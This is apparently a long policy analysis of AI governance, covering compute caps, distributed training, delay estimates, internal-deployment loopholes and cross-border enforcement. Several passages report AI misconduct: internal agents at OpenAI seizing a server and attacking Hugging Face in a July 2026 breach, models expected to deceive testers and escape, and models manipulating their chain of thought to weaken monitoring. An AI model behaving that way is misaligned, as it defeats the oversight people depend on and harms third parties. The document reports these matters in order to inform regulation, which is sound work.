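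These differences help explain why Aguirre writes that current chips have the hardware for a first version of his scheme, while Ansari classes on-chip metering as research. Existing counters may be good enough for a regulator overseeing cooperative domestic companies, but they are not good enough for two rival states that each expect the other to cheat. Ansari recommends aiming for meters that reveal tampering, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use, because no chip can be completely tamper-proof.

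Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure meters and another four years to spread them widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. Scher and colleagues think that once the development work is done and governments know where existing chips are, engineers could retrofit those chips in one to two years. Until then, a treaty would depend on inspectors in data centres. Where inspectors could not get enough assurance, the MIRI draft would have the chips switched off.

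A simpler idea is to connect chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, chips needed much faster connections to train a model than to run one, so slow cables would let a data centre run models for customers but not train them. Advances in distributed training make this less reliable.

### Training spread over many sites

In distributed training, separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model and exchange compressed updates only occasionally, so an ordinary internet connection can be enough to link them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer that trains for up to two years and keeps each site's computing speed below that of 16 H100s, the limit in the MIRI draft.

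| Training compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute for an equally good model in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column shows what the developer loses by hiding. Small sites cannot hold a large model, so the developer has to train a small one for longer than is efficient. At 10²⁶ FLOP, about four-fifths of the computation is wasted.

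A low cap is therefore cheap to break, though the resulting model would be far behind today's frontier. Secretly training a frontier model would cost billions of dollars and take many workers. A shortage of chips might not prevent this, since 4,706 sites with 16 H100s each would need about 75,000 chips, which is fewer than the lowest estimate of the number smuggled into China.

These figures rely heavily on extrapolation. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and Rahman extends results from at most 16 groups of chips to thousands. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good training data. Rahman considers it well established that distributed training can cross the proposed limits, but very uncertain what the exact numbers are at the largest scales.

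Rahman rates one countermeasure, a register of chips with built-in location checks, as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states. The checks would time a chip's replies to stations at known locations. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far the chip can be from each station. Most chips in use today cannot do this.

Whistleblower rewards need no new hardware, and every extra site adds people who might report a violation. In the United States, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report illegal chip exports. Rahman proposes a similar programme for unauthorised training runs. Inspections also help, because a single site can contain evidence that leads to the others.

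Rahman also recommends registering clusters by total memory as well as speed, and the MIRI draft includes such a rule. The rule would raise the hardware cost of a secret 10²⁵ run by about half, to roughly $46 million, and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. It would have little effect on a 10²⁴ run, because the $1.6 million setup already stays within the memory limit. Rahman advises against capping internet speeds, which would hurt everyone, and against monitoring internet traffic, which is too easy to disguise.

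### How long a cap delays a dangerous ability

The main objection to a cap is that better methods steadily reduce the compute a given ability needs. Call the yearly factor *g*. If an ability needs 100 times more compute than the cap allows, it needs 100/*g* times more after one year and 100/*g*² after two. Developers can reach it within the cap once these reductions multiply to 100:

delay in years = ln(100) / ln(*g*)

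Here ln is the natural logarithm. The result depends heavily on *g*, which researchers know only roughly. The eight-month halving time mentioned earlier corresponds to a *g* of about 3, but that estimate covers only pre-training (Epoch AI, *Algorithmic progress in language models*). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives the newest estimate for all stages of training. The central estimate is 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure.

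| *g* | Basis | Delay from a cap 100 times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's 2026 range | 6.6 years |
| 3 | Pre-training only, 2024 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 2025 estimate | 2.6 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | 2.0 years |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's 2026 range | 1.2 years |
| 60 | MIRI, 2025 | 1.1 years |

Two years is therefore the best single estimate, but a weak one. Epoch AI's author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" because companies rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks go out of date quickly.

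The fall in the price of using a model is the wrong input for this calculation, because it also reflects better chips, companies' pricing decisions and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Putting 900 into the formula would give a delay of only eight months.

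The formula also assumes that somebody could train the model today if there were no cap. For abilities still out of reach, a cap also stops training runs from growing. Suppose the largest runs now use 10²⁷ FLOP, a new ability would need 10²⁸ with today's methods, and training compute would otherwise keep growing fivefold a year.

| | Ability arrives if *g* = 3 | Ability arrives if *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
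| No cap | After 0.9 years | After 0.6 years |
| Cap of 10²⁷ FLOP | After 2.1 years | After 1.0 year |
| Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | After 8.4 years | After 4.0 years |

Aguirre's cap, if nobody lowered it, would delay this ability by 5 to 15 months. The MIRI cap would delay it by about 3.5 to 7.5 years.

The real delay could be longer, because a cap might also lower *g*. Many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out an extreme case in which abilities stop improving once compute stops growing. Distillation would also help less, since developers can copy an ability only from a model that already has it.

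There is evidence against relying on this. The experiment used tiny models, and Epoch AI notes that abilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. If compute were scarce, researchers would also work harder to get the most out of small runs.

### Lowering the cap and restricting research

Governments could answer this objection by lowering the cap as methods improve. If *g* = 10, the MIRI cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in two years to keep abilities constant. A single H100 can perform 10²² FLOP in about four months, and Scher and colleagues do not expect governments ever to register single chips. If *g* = 3, the cap would reach 10²² FLOP after 4.2 years. A cap that started at 10²⁷ FLOP could fall for five to ten years before it became this hard to enforce, but it would permit much more capable models from the beginning.

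Lowering the cap therefore gains time only until the clusters that matter become too small to find. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes that governments would need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. The MIRI draft, which Barnett co-wrote, would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, distributed training and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses such as drug discovery would remain unrestricted.

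The draft suggests that officials could monitor this research because few people do it. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Rahman assumes that such restrictions would be only partly effective and that software would still improve by 50% a year. At that rate, a cap set at a hundredth of the compute an ability now needs would delay that ability by more than 11 years.

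Research restrictions are also the hardest part of the plan to justify and enforce. A few people with ordinary computers might find a better method, and a government could hide such work in a military laboratory. A single discovery can also undo years of restraint. By one estimate, the transformer alone reduced the compute needed sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at *g* = 3. In the United States, a ban would raise free speech questions. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional.

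Rules for human researchers do not restrain AI models that do research. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips can run on a few. If such a model could substantially speed up AI research, governments would have to monitor how people use it, even on small clusters. The MIRI draft allows existing models to run because its authors judged in August 2025 that those models were not obviously capable of such a speedup. Providers now rely on their models for research and programming, so this judgment needs revisiting before anyone adopts the draft.

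### What the delay is worth

A delay of two to four years is valuable if people use it well. Safety researchers could look for reliable ways to control more capable models, and governments could prepare for job losses or AI-assisted attacks. Scher and colleagues think that even a five-year pause might be too short, and designed their agreement to last for decades if necessary. They also accept that a halt would postpone the benefits of better AI.

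Governments could use the time to improve verification, but secure on-chip meters would take at least five and a half years to develop, on the estimate Ansari cites. That is longer than the delay from a cap 100 times too low at either *g* = 3 or *g* = 10. Governments would have to start developing the meters well before they agreed on a cap, or restrict research to make the delay longer.

Chips also keep accumulating during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind when both pause. If the follower cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it cheats after two years, it needs less than six months, because it has more chips. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so both sides need more monitoring to feel safe. In the paper's main example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19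 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the months are not forecasts. The mechanism is plausible, though, and any cap that limits training but not the number of chips is vulnerable to it. The MIRI draft would allow its council to limit yearly chip production for this reason. Aguirre's cap has no such limit, so the remote permissions on large clusters would have to keep working as the number of chips grew.

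## Choosing between a training limit and deployment rules

Whether a training limit or a deployment rule works better depends on the danger a government wants to prevent. The two also need different evidence, because nobody can test a model before it is trained, and testing it after release may be too late.

### Five dangers compared

Deployment rules work best against misuse by customers. Suppose a criminal group uses a hosted model to break into hospital networks. The rules apply at release, when the provider has to describe the risks and its safeguards, and again when someone discovers the misuse. The provider's logs can then help the authority learn who the attackers are and how they work. If the safeguards have failed, some hospitals will suffer, but the provider can still close the group's accounts, block the technique or withdraw the model. A training limit could prevent the attacks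 only if the authority predicted them before the model existed, and it would also deny the model to the hospitals' own security staff. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), considers the need for such defences the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly.

Harm from internal use can start before release, as it did in the July 2026 breach, so a rule that starts at release cannot prevent it. A rule on internal use can take effect when staff first connect a model to company systems, if the authority knows that the model exists and what it can reach. If that rule fails, the provider can switch off its own copies of the model but cannot reverse what they did to others. A cap on training compute would help only if it was low enough to prevent the model from being trained. It is unclear whether even a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have stopped OpenAI from training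 the models involved in the breach.

Thieves can copy a model's weights as soon as training ends. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 200 billion parameters fills 400 gigabytes, which takes about 53 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A report within 72 hours would arrive long after the theft, though perhaps in time to warn likely targets. To prevent the theft, the authority must know how well the company protects its weights while the model is still secret. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that an internal model may be worth more to a thief than any model on sale, while competition discourages companies from investing in slow and expensive security. A cap on training compute reduces what there is to steal but doesn't protect models trained below the cap.

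An open-weight release is as hard to reverse as a theft of the weights, so a deployment rule has to work before publication. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act lets a provider publish its transparency report at the same time as the model, so the authority might learn of a dangerous ability only after thousands of people have the weights. A training-compute cap applies earlier and doesn't require testing the model, but the authority must know about the training run. If both fail, governments can still make the harm harder to cause. For example, they can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. A California bill that OpenAI endorsed in September would do this (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

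Some researchers also fear a model that would be too dangerous to exist because it could deceive its testers and escape from the company's computers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, quotes one who expects that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Deployment rules would apply too late to prevent such an escape. A training limit could prevent the model from being created, but the authority would have to set the limit without knowing at what scale models become dangerous. If the limit was too high, prevention would depend on someone noticing the danger during training. Periodic inspections would provide some evidence, although a model that can deceive its testers might pass them.

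A training limit always acts before the model exists, so the table gives times only for deployment rules.

| Danger | When a deployment rule acts, and what the authority must know | What the authority must know for a training limit | What remains if the rule fails | Better suited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | At release: the model's abilities. Later: who is misusing it | That models of this scale help attackers more than defenders | Close accounts, add safeguards, withdraw the model | Deployment rule |
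| Harm from internal use | When staff start to rely on the model: that it exists and what it can reach | That models of this scale may escape control | Switch off the provider's copies; repair the damage | Deployment rule that covers internal use |
| Theft of weights | Before the theft: how well the provider protects the weights | That models of this scale are too dangerous in a thief's hands | Warn likely targets and strengthen their defences | Security duty from the start of training |
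| Open-weight release | Before publication: the model's dangerous abilities | That someone plans a run above the cap | Defences against the harm itself | Approval before release; a cap against developers who would publish anyway |
| Model too dangerous to exist | Too late | The scale at which the danger begins | Containment, if it is still possible | Training limit |

### How internal models escape the rules

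Kwon and Casper examined four frameworks: the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025. An internal model can be riskier than the version customers get because companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally. These versions comply with any request, and companies may let them change the company's code or start training runs.

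All four frameworks are unclear about which internal models they cover. The Senate bill defines deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer". Companies would have to hand over code, training data and weights when the Department of Energy asked, but the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would not apply to one that stayed in the developer's custody. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, large developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could describe three months of daily use by 40 engineers as testing.

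According to a recital, one of the notes that introduce and explain the EU AI Act, a provider can place a model on the market by building it into its own system. Kwon and Casper expect most working internal models to come under the Act in this way. They also write that the detailed Model Report is due only when a provider places a model on the market, which would leave the AI Office with little more than the general safety framework. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if the recital applies, the report should be due as well. A recital has less legal force than an article, so a provider can dispute this until the Commission or a court settles the matter.

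Internal models also change faster than the checks on them. A company that sells a model has to keep each version fairly stable for its customers. But its engineers might assess an internal model in January, then retrain it on company data and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March the model could be much more capable, even if the company considered each change too small to report. California's quarterly summary would eventually mention the model, but it would not have to include the underlying test results.

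The authority may not know that an internal model exists. When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it and competitors examine it, but an internal model gets none of this attention. The authority can demand documents from companies the law covers, but it may need those documents to find out which companies are covered. New York partly solves this by making large developers register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, though the register doesn't identify their internal models.

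This gap becomes much more serious if providers hold back their strongest models. In November 2026, Mills reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some want training to stop. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the July breach supports this.

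Suppose a provider finishes such a model and uses it internally for 18 months. California would receive about six confidential summaries, and the public would get no transparency report. If the FRONTIER Act's duties were fully in force and the provider were very large, a licensed assessor would also have written at least three reports on it. The provider could still earn money by selling the model's results, such as a drug design. That would probably not count as deployment, because the customer never uses the model. Strict rules on release could therefore make it more attractive to keep a model internal.

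Kwon and Casper suggest tying duties to what a model does, for instance whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This targets the risk well but depends on what the company reports. Counting the computation the model uses inside the company is easier to verify. For example, 10,000 agents running on a model with 200 billion active parameters, each writing 50 tokens a second, would reach a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 58 days. But a few agents with access to a sensitive system could do great damage long before then.

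### Arguments for regulating use

*We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) compares AI rules with criminal law. Almost anyone could commit a crime, but the state punishes people for what they do. Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded several AI companies, adds that no pre-release test can cover every task and tool a model will encounter. He would keep such tests as a baseline and rely mainly on independent assessment of how models behave in use.

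Testing has limits, and evidence from real use is better than a guess about what a model might do. But states restrict explosives and plutonium before anyone misuses them, because punishment cannot undo a mass killing. A model also differs from a human criminal in that someone with stolen weights can make 10,000 copies of it.

Frazier and Reddie (2025) make a similar argument in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*. In their analogy, a careful driver in a large pickup truck at 10 miles an hour is less dangerous than a teenager in a small Fiat at 90. Frazier and Reddie want regulators to look at a model's training data and intended use, and warn that strict compute thresholds could hold back large models for climate research or public health.

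That warning applies more to a cap than to a threshold, because a threshold leaves training legal. Frazier and Reddie accept compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Many of the harms they describe, such as biased or unreliable answers, come from models far below the frontier and need separate rules in any case. Their comparison also assumes a driver is in control, but no user asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

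Steven Koonin, a former US energy official, accepts rules on use but thinks limits on development are unworkable. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that training leaves no distinctive trace and that a bedroom can serve as a laboratory. He also doubts that voters would give up benefits such as better cancer diagnosis for long.

Koonin's bedroom example is an exaggeration for frontier models. Training a 70-billion-parameter model, the size he mentions, on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single H100 would need about 200 years, and finishing in a week would take more than 10,000 of them. His point is much stronger for small models and for adapting existing ones. He is also right that a cap is politically difficult, though voters may find it easier to forgo a future model than to lose one they already use.

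Koonin would require companies to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, tests and incidents for a government body to inspect, instead of requiring approval before release. This is not purely a deployment rule, because the records would cover models still in development.

### Arguments for acting at training

The MIRI researchers who propose the low cap are worried about harms that nobody can undo, such as the escape of a model more capable than people. Pachocki, who works at OpenAI, is also worried. OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He reports that this monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards that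 companies must meet before they scale up further.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also wants to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up. But he rejects a pause, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as calling "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, replies that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. The disagreement depends largely on how long safety research will take, which nobody can reliably estimate.

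A training limit has the advantage of covering internal models without having to define internal use. Supporters also point out that an authority can measure compute, which helps with enforcement, though compute is a weak indicator of danger.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether Amodei should decide how fast frontier AI advances, because Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when he proposed slowing down. A slowdown could protect that lead. The risks may still be real, but Karpf gives a good reason for a public authority to set any limit.

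### Approval before release

Under most current rules, the provider decides whether its model is safe enough to release. In June 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block a release if the risk is unacceptable, as the FAA can with an unsafe aircraft. A qualified outside tester would first examine any model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Amodei would reserve stricter measures for a time when AI resembles "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft.

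Approval would help most with open-weight models, because the authority would see the test results while it could still prevent publication. It would do little about a model a company never planned to release. The required tests could also increase the danger inside the company, since testers often switch off safeguards, as OpenAI did before the July breach. An approval law should therefore also set security standards for the tests.

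Slow approval is another problem. In the same essay, Amodei complains that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. Even a 90-day review would be long for a provider that releases several major models a year. A long wait also widens the gap between the models inside a company and those the public can use. Koonin notes that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly rules out mandatory licensing, so requiring approval in the United States would probably take a new law.

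### Duties that start earlier, with a cap in reserve

The FRONTIER Act combines several of these approaches. A large developer would have to register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, and the duties of a very large developer's licensed assessor extend to internal use. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, which is tiny for a company that must have spent at least $1 billion on AI to be covered. The assessor's standard is also loose. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so one with enormous expected benefits could pass despite a serious chance of disaster.

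Companies already use stricter checks that a law could adopt. According to Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. A legislature could require every large provider to run such an evaluation and send the result to the authority before giving the model to more staff or connecting it to sensitive systems. The authority would then also have a clear date for the start of internal use.

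By November, Amodei had moved closer to a combined system. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles for legislation, which include outside testing, evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever more capable successors.

A government could also prepare a cap without imposing it. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Preparing a cap would not block useful training today, but officials would have to start building the chip register well before they had evidence that the cap was needed.

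The law would also need to define that evidence. For instance, the cap could take effect if licensed assessors reported that they could no longer reliably monitor the newest models. The law should state what would end the cap, or it could outlast its purpose.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes a limit of this kind based on a model's performance instead of its compute. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Better training methods let developers train more capable models under a compute cap, but under a perplexity limit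 they would only bring a company to the limit sooner.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total log-perplexity of 700 on the same passage. The model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70 per token, and the one that splits it into 1,250 scores 0.56. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

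*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) raises more serious problems. A company could make a capable model look worse than it is, for example by training it never to write the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would have to look for subtler versions of this trick. The limit also doesn't cover reinforcement learning after pre-training, which may be enough to produce AI that does research better than people. And unless the agreement restricts research too, companies could save up better methods and advance very quickly once the agreement ended. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as a first step, provided a reasonable third party oversees it.

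### What each approach costs

| Approach | Providers | Regulators | New entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and incident reports | Staff time, audits | Enough experts to read and check the reports | Low if the law exempts small companies |
| Duties on internal use | Continuous records; slower internal work | Secure access and skilled inspectors | Low until they approach the frontier |
| Approval before release | Delayed income | Testing every covered model on time | High fixed cost for a first frontier model |
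| Training cap | Loss of any model above the cap | Chip register, monitoring and inspections | Depends on whether rivals keep models above the cap |

Delay would probably cost a large provider much more than paperwork would. For the hosted model in the earlier example, which makes a profit of $12 million a day, a 60-day review would postpone $720 million in profit. A provider could reduce this cost by giving testers access before training was complete. Under a cap, it would lose all the income from any model it could not train, but would save the cost of training.

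Approval would be expensive for regulators because they could not choose which models to examine. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus fees, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. If five companies each released four major models a year, the $100 million would provide at most $5 million per review. A training cap would cost more to enforce the smaller the clusters it covered.

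Fixed costs hurt new entrants most. A $5 million safety review is 0.025% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 5% for one that earns $100 million. Lehane wants to exempt start-ups and researchers far from the frontier. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors make the same argument for basing coverage on research spending. An exemption helps until a small company builds a frontier model, which the public has as much reason to want reviewed as a large company's model. A government could then subsidise the testing without lowering the standard.

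A cap on training compute would stop the leaders from training ever larger models, which would give smaller companies time to catch up. But if the leaders could keep using models they had already trained above the cap, as the MIRI draft would allow, they would have larger models than any newcomer could legally train.

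## Enforcing the rules across borders

A provider can train a model in one country, run it in a second and sell it in many others. A government can enforce its rules on the provider only where it has power over the provider's sales, staff, money or machines. The EU has few frontier providers of its own, so it relies mainly on its power over sales.

### What the EU can do alone

The AI Act imposes the same duties on any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission, a company does this when it first makes the model available there, for example through a cloud service, an app or a download.

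Before selling a general-purpose AI model in the EU, a foreign provider must appoint an authorised representative there. The guide *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the representative's tasks, which include checking that the technical documentation exists, keeping copies for ten years and helping with investigations. A representative who suspects that the provider is breaking the Act must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. The AI Office therefore has a contact in the EU, a set of documents and perhaps an early warning of violations. But only the provider is liable for fines, so the EU cannot collect them from the representative if the provider refuses to pay.

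For most large providers, losing the EU market would be worse than a fine. A provider that earns a quarter of its €20 billion turnover in the EU would face a maximum fine of €600 million, but leaving would cost it €5 billion in sales every year. If it earned only 2% of its turnover there, its EU sales would be €400 million, and at a 20% margin the maximum fine would equal seven and a half years of EU profit. Such a company might leave, although leaving would not cancel a fine for earlier breaches.

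Other governments can also oppose enforcement. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative responded to EU rules for American technology companies by threatening fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named the AI company Mistral among them. The Commission has to expect a trade dispute whenever it considers a severe measure against an American provider.

### Three cases

**A foreign provider that sells in the EU.** A Californian company sells a hosted model to European banks and has a subsidiary in Dublin. If the company fails to report a serious incident, the Commission can investigate and fine it. If it does not pay, European courts can seize money it holds in the EU. The Commission can also have the model withdrawn, which would end the company's income from it in Europe.

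The EU can enforce its rules only in its own market. A model it removed from that market would keep running in Texas, where a criminal could use it against a European bank. The AI Office's tests also depend on the provider's home government. An order like the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models could lock out its testers even if the provider wanted to cooperate.

A provider might keep its newest model in California for internal use and sell Europeans an older one. The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include using a model in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If the new model checks every message that European customers send to the old one, the Commission could argue that the EU AI Act covers both. That argument would not apply if the provider used the new model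 only to research better training methods. The Commission's interpretation does not bind the EU's Court of Justice, so a provider could challenge it.

Another clause of the Act applies when a company abroad runs an AI system, such as a recruitment tool, whose output people use in the EU. That clause does not trigger the duties for general-purpose models. The AI Office may still learn something about the withheld model if the company used it to write training data for a model on sale in Europe, because that model's technical file must describe where its data came from.

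If the internal model's agents broke into a European company, prosecutors could open a criminal case and ask the United States for evidence under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. This would happen only after the damage was done, so Europeans depend on American law and on the provider to prevent such a break-in.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory with no office or assets in Europe trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights for anyone to download. The model is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the open-source exemption in *Article 54* does not apply and the laboratory needs a representative in the EU. If the laboratory ignores the Act, the Commission can fine it but would probably be unable to collect, because courts elsewhere generally do not enforce another government's fines.

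In an earlier cross-border case, data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, more than €90 million in total between 2022 and 2024. In response to the Dutch fine, Clearview said that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

The EU has more power over those who pass the model on. It can act against websites that host the weights and have offices in Europe, and against European businesses that build products on the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider if the original developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence. This rule could matter for Llama 4, released in April 2025, because Meta's licence withheld rights from users based in the EU.

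These measures could remove the model from hospitals and banks but not from private computers. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The DeepSeek app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the weights and run them at home.

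### What cooperation on deployment rules requires

To close these gaps, authorities need help from the countries where providers are based. They first need compatible definitions of an incident. If a model's weights are stolen and nobody is hurt, the provider must tell the EU but need not tell California, so California's officials may not know about the theft and be able to warn the EU. The definitions can differ as long as each authority receives reports of at least the events its partners want to know about.

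Authorities also need to exchange confidential reports, which may describe flaws that attackers could still use. SB 53 lists the bodies that California may share incident reports with, and none of them is a foreign authority. Financial investigators solved a similar problem through the Egmont Group, whose members in more than 170 countries exchange reports of suspicious payments. A member needs the sender's consent to pass on what it receives.

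If governments accepted each other's assessments, providers would not have to repeat the same test for each one. The EU and the United States do this for inspections of medicine factories. The US Food and Drug Administration first examined the inspectorates of EU countries one by one, and finished the last in July 2019, five years after the groundwork began. A similar agreement for AI would require each side to trust the other's testers, so it would probably also take years.

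Such trust requires technically competent authorities. An authority that cannot test a frontier model itself has to accept what the provider or a foreign government tells it. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes governments of the Global South as watching from the sidelines.

Finally, cooperation has to include the countries where the leading providers are based, above all the United States and China. The United States still has no federal reporting law, and Görgen points out that the White House commitments don't name a public authority to receive reports. Until Congress acts, the AI Office's closest counterparts for exchanging reports are two state offices in California and New York.

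### How far existing frameworks go

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, has done the most work on definitions. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system causes harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. In the 2026 breach, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own server would be a hazard and the attack on Hugging Face an incident. An authority that used both categories could have received the earlier warning that California's definition left out. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it. But the framework is voluntary, sets no deadlines, and doesn't require anyone to send or receive reports.

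The G7's Hiroshima process began in 2023 under Japan's presidency and produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report how they follow the code by answering a common questionnaire on topics such as risk assessment and security. The OECD published the first 20 sets of answers that April. The answers make company practices easier to compare, but the companies write them and nobody verifies them. Because companies report only periodically, an authority would also learn little from the answers about a recent breach.

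The international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, brings together government testers. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU. Members have jointly tested the same models to find out why their results differ, which they would need to know before relying on one another's assessments. No member's law yet gives a provider credit for passing another member's test. Political support has also weakened. CSIS observes that international AI summits have shifted their focus from safety to investment and adoption, and that the British and American institutes have both removed "safety" from their names. The network also removed the word from its name in December 2025.

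China has its own binding rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if their services could influence public opinion. If a foreign service breaks the rules, officials can have it blocked. But companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China are exempt, so the rules largely don't cover internal use. Since November 2025, network operators have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. A Chinese hospital hacked by an AI agent would have to report the attack, but it is less clear whether a laboratory would have to report an attack by its own agents on someone else.

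| Condition | OECD framework | Hiroshima process | Network of institutes | China's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible definitions | Yes | Common questions, but no trigger for an incident report | Shared test methods, still in development | Separate definitions |
| Exchange of confidential reports | No | No; answers are public | No duty to share | No |
| Acceptance of each other's assessments | No | No | Joint tests without legal effect | No |
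| Technically able authorities | Creates none | Creates none | Yes, in several members | Yes, within China |
| Coverage of leading countries | United States but not China | United States but not China | United States but not China | China only |

Nothing in the table requires American and Chinese authorities to tell each other about an incident. The most promising way to fill this gap is the bilateral channel the two governments agreed on in September, described below.

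### What a compute limit needs in addition

A limit on training compute needs everything above except common incident reports. It also needs every state that could train above the limit to take part, because companies in a state that stays out can still exceed it. Rival states need a way to check compliance that each side trusts, which is difficult with today's chips. States also need a reason to join and a credible response to breaches.

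The number of states that have to take part depends on the limit. The table shows how many H100 chips a developer would have to run at full speed for a year to exceed a given limit. In practice, a developer might need two or three times as many. The 2025 price was about $31,000 per chip.

| Cap | H100s needed to exceed it in a year | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | $1 million |
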